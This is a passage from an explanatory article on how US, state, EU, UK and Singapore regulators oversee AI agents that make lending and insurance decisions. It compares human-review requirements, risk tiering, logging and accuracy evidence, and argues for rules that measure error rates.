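| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | Whether it may refuse an applicant or only draft a memo |
| Risk | What happens if its output is unfit for its purpose | Bad loans, or wrongly refused applicants |
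| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorized actions | An underwriter's approval before a refusal letter goes out |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | A named executive who receives reports of errors |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Staff who can process loans while the agent is off |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Test results, logs and internal audit reports |

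The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the agent and can step in. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the person on the loop should have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority, and that a bank may choose its level of human involvement partly by the number of cases. The number of cases also matters for a person in the loop, since an underwriter who has to approve 200 of an agent's decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

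The amount of testing and the independence of the testers may depend on how important the use is. The framework also says that ideas from model validation may need adapting for systems that can give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring both is useful when, for example, a loan agent is right 97% of the time but misreads every payslip from one large employer.

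The assurance pillar covers internal audit, testing, record-keeping and the risks of relying on suppliers. The OCC describes it as evidence that controls keep operating effectively. That evidence may not show that the decisions are right. For example, an internal auditor could confirm from the logs that an underwriter approved every refusal but still not know how many were mistakes.

The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording is mild, stating that a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible harm grows and that a bank "may" document what an agent is for. Morrison Foerster still advises banks to read the framework for what examiners may consider. A bank whose examiner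 is working from a list of 16 topics would be sensible to prepare to discuss each one.

### Which tier would a loan agent be in?

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests judging a use by its possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Other factors include whether someone can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are, and what else the agent can access.

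Three versions of a loan agent show how this might work. The rankings illustrate the method and do not come from the OCC.

| | Writes a memo for an underwriter | Approves small loans, sends the rest to staff | Approves and refuses all loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority transferred** | Little | Some | Nearly all |
| **Human oversight** | Approval of every loan | Approval of large loans and all refusals | Monitoring only |
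| **Who bears the errors** | The bank and applicants | Mostly the bank | The bank and applicants |
| **Reversibility** | The underwriter can correct the memo | Hard once the money is out | Refusals are reversible, if somebody notices |
| **Likely tier** | Lower | Middle | Highest |

The memo agent's low ranking depends on the underwriter reading more than the memo. A bank could find out which tier the agent belongs in by planting a few wrong figures in memos and counting how many the underwriters catch.

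### Less attention to paperwork

In August, a few months before the framework appeared, the OCC and FDIC issued new standards directing their examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the standards also limit supervisory lookbacks.

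This could be an improvement if examiners spend less time on whether a bank has a policy and more on whether its agent works. But much of the OCC's framework is process and documentation, so an examiner who finds a bank's records of its agent inadequate may have little basis for formal criticism unless the gaps point to a large financial risk. Wrongly refusing loans rarely creates such a risk. If a lender turns away 80 people who would have repaid and loses $400 of profit on each, it loses $32,000, which would not be material to most banks. Other laws still protect those applicants, including a requirement that lenders give specific reasons for a refusal, but those laws have different tests from an examination of the bank's financial health.

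### State bank supervisors

State agencies have told banks more than federal agencies have about what examiners may ask. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a guide for state examiners. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The nonbank firms include mortgage companies like Better, which underwrites loans inside ChatGPT.

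*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a guide containing questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. The article also reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. That figure counts banks regardless of size, and the OCC supervises the four largest, which have national charters. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the guide covers generative AI, which the federal model guidance leaves out.

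PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November, state regulators were making AI part of routine examinations and giving firms clearer expectations for documenting how they use it. A bank that has to list its agents may discover some that its managers didn't know about, but the list won't include error rates unless examiners ask for them.

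### Insurers

US states regulate insurance, and their association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. By late 2025 about half the states had issued a version of it. The bulletin mainly explains how existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling apply when an insurer uses AI. States that issue it expect each insurer to have a written AI program, to make senior managers responsible for that program, and to match its controls to the harm a wrong decision could do to customers.

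Regulators can ask an insurer for the program and for records of how it validated and tested its systems, including tests for declining accuracy. But the bulletin doesn't set a test that a claims agent must pass, and an insurer may show in other ways that it obeys the law.

A dozen states began piloting a companion questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, in 2026. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. The tool should help regulators decide which insurers to examine closely. Insurers fill it in themselves, so one that has never re-examined a sample of its agent's refusals has no error rate to report.

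### What a medical reviewer has to do

Some states have stricter rules for health insurance, where a wrong refusal can delay treatment. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care because the care isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another health professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

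The California law also prohibits AI tools from basing a determination solely on data about a group of patients. This addresses complaints like those patients made about nH Predict, which forecast a patient's needs from millions of other cases. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes to improve its accuracy.

Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a refusal personally, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas went further in 2025 and prohibited automated systems from making such refusals even in part. All three states let insurers use AI for other work, and California's prohibition doesn't apply to approvals. An insurer could therefore have an agent approve simple requests and send the rest to clinicians. The agent would then have no part in refusals,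 which are the decisions an insurer has least reason to check.

These duties take much more work than signing a refusal. If reading a patient's file takes ten minutes, reviewing 300,000 refusals would take 50,000 hours of a clinician's time. At about one claim per second, the pace alleged in the Cigna lawsuit, it would take about 83 hours. California and Arizona set no minimum time for a review, but an insurer's computer logs could show whether the reviewer opened the file.

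It is harder to tell whether a clinician who did open the file exercised independent judgment. The clinician could follow a machine's mistake in good faith, as radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, and the insurer's records would still show that every requirement of the Arizona law had been met.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk uses of AI, but they don't yet apply to lenders and insurers. High-risk uses include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risks or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Most other financial uses are outside these categories. For example, the rules don't cover an agent that refuses a loan to a company or a home insurance claim for a water-damaged kitchen.

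A system that does only preparatory work is sometimes exempt from the high-risk rules, but not if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation. An agent that calculates an applicant's income for an underwriter may well do that, so a European bank can't safely assume that its memo agent is exempt.

The Act divides duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan agent is both provider and deployer.

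The Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require deployers to measure how many errors those people catch.

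The system must also automatically log events so that people can later trace what it did. Deployers generally have to keep these logs for at least six months, though banks keep theirs under financial services rules. Six months would be short for lending, because a loan may default after two years, and an investigator would then want to know what the agent had read.

The Act requires a level of accuracy "appropriate" for the system's purpose, and the provider must declare that level and how it was measured. This comes closer to evidence of correct output than anything in the OCC's framework. But the Act sets no minimum, and a provider could declare a figure based only on approved borrowers, which would leave out applicants the system wrongly refused.

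Providers of credit and insurance systems usually assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor. Before first use, deployers must assess how these systems could affect people's fundamental rights. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is whichever is higher.

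These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A lender that deploys an agent now has about a year before it needs the logs, the trained overseers and the accuracy figures. Many of the loans from that year will still be outstanding when the duties start, and the lender may have no good record of how the agent decided on them.

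EU data protection law already restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, a person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank can't avoid the rule simply by having an employee pass on the automated result.

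### Britain and Singapore

Britain regulates AI in finance mostly through rules that don't mention AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has had principles for model risk management since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Unlike the US guidance, their definition of a model includes those whose output is text or another qualitative result. An agent built on a language model can therefore fall under the same principles as a credit-scoring model, including the one on independent validation.

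The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers get them. An insurer that hands home insurance claims to an AI agent therefore needs some evidence of how customers fared, not just an AI policy. Complaints data would be weak evidence, and the duty largely leaves firms to decide what evidence to collect.

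Britain also makes senior managers at financial firms personally accountable for the areas they run. In the US, American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every AI agent in its critical business processes "without making a phone call first". A British bank should find that easier. The manager it names may still not know how often the agent is wrong, but personal accountability gives them a reason to find out.

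In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the guidelines, firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, judge how much each one matters, and apply controls throughout its life. US federal agencies left agents out of their guidance on models, citing the speed of change. Singapore dealt with the same difficulty by keeping its proposals general and scaling them to the risk.

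### What the requirements prove

Regulators ask for two broad kinds of evidence, one about results, such as whether forecasts came true or how customers fared, and one about how the firm is organized. A firm can meet the organizational requirements with documents, a named owner or a person who approves each decision.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Evidence about results | Documents, owners and people |
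|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance (2026) | No, and it excludes agents | Comparison of forecasts with outcomes | Policies and clear roles |
| OCC framework | No | Testing and monitoring that a bank may do | Permitted uses, accountable executives, human approval |
| NAIC bulletin | Only through the laws it explains | Records of testing, on request | A written AI program with senior oversight |
| California law on medical refusals | Yes | Periodic review of the tool's performance | A qualified clinician makes the decision |
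| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for these uses | A declared level of accuracy | Logs, technical documents, trained overseers |
| UK Consumer Duty | Yes | Monitoring of customers' outcomes | Regular reports to the board |

The strongest evidence about results comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes, but the US guidance that recommends this comparison does not cover agents. None of the six sets a maximum error rate. The US rail regulator did set numerical limits in its inspection waivers, but they apply to the defects found in the track, not to the defects that a machine misses.

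The measures in the right-hand column are still useful. Logs are needed to find every customer affected by a repeated mistake, and without an accountable owner, nobody may have the job of looking. But like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, these measures don't show how many decisions were right.

Regulators have reasons not to set fixed rules yet. The OCC expects the technology, its risks and the right controls to keep changing, and it calls its framework a "living document". A detailed rule written for the agents of 2024 might now require banks to run tests that are no longer very informative. Rules also cost money to follow, and the OCC (2026) presented the April revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. In late 2025 it also warned that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system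 risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025).

Critics reply that banks are using agents anyway. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical at this speed, but argues that banks still have to face the risks. In September, state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, takes a position between the two. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners have tools they can use now to make sure these systems operate safely.

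The pace of change is a stronger argument against rules about technology than against rules about results. A regulator could require businesses to re-examine a random sample of refusals each quarter and report how many were wrong. That rule would make as much sense for next year's agent as for this year's, or for a department staffed entirely by people. It would be practical for many insurance claims, where an experienced adjuster can reopen the file. It would work less well for loans, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. Before setting a maximum error rate for loan refusals, a regulator would have to decide what counts as an error.
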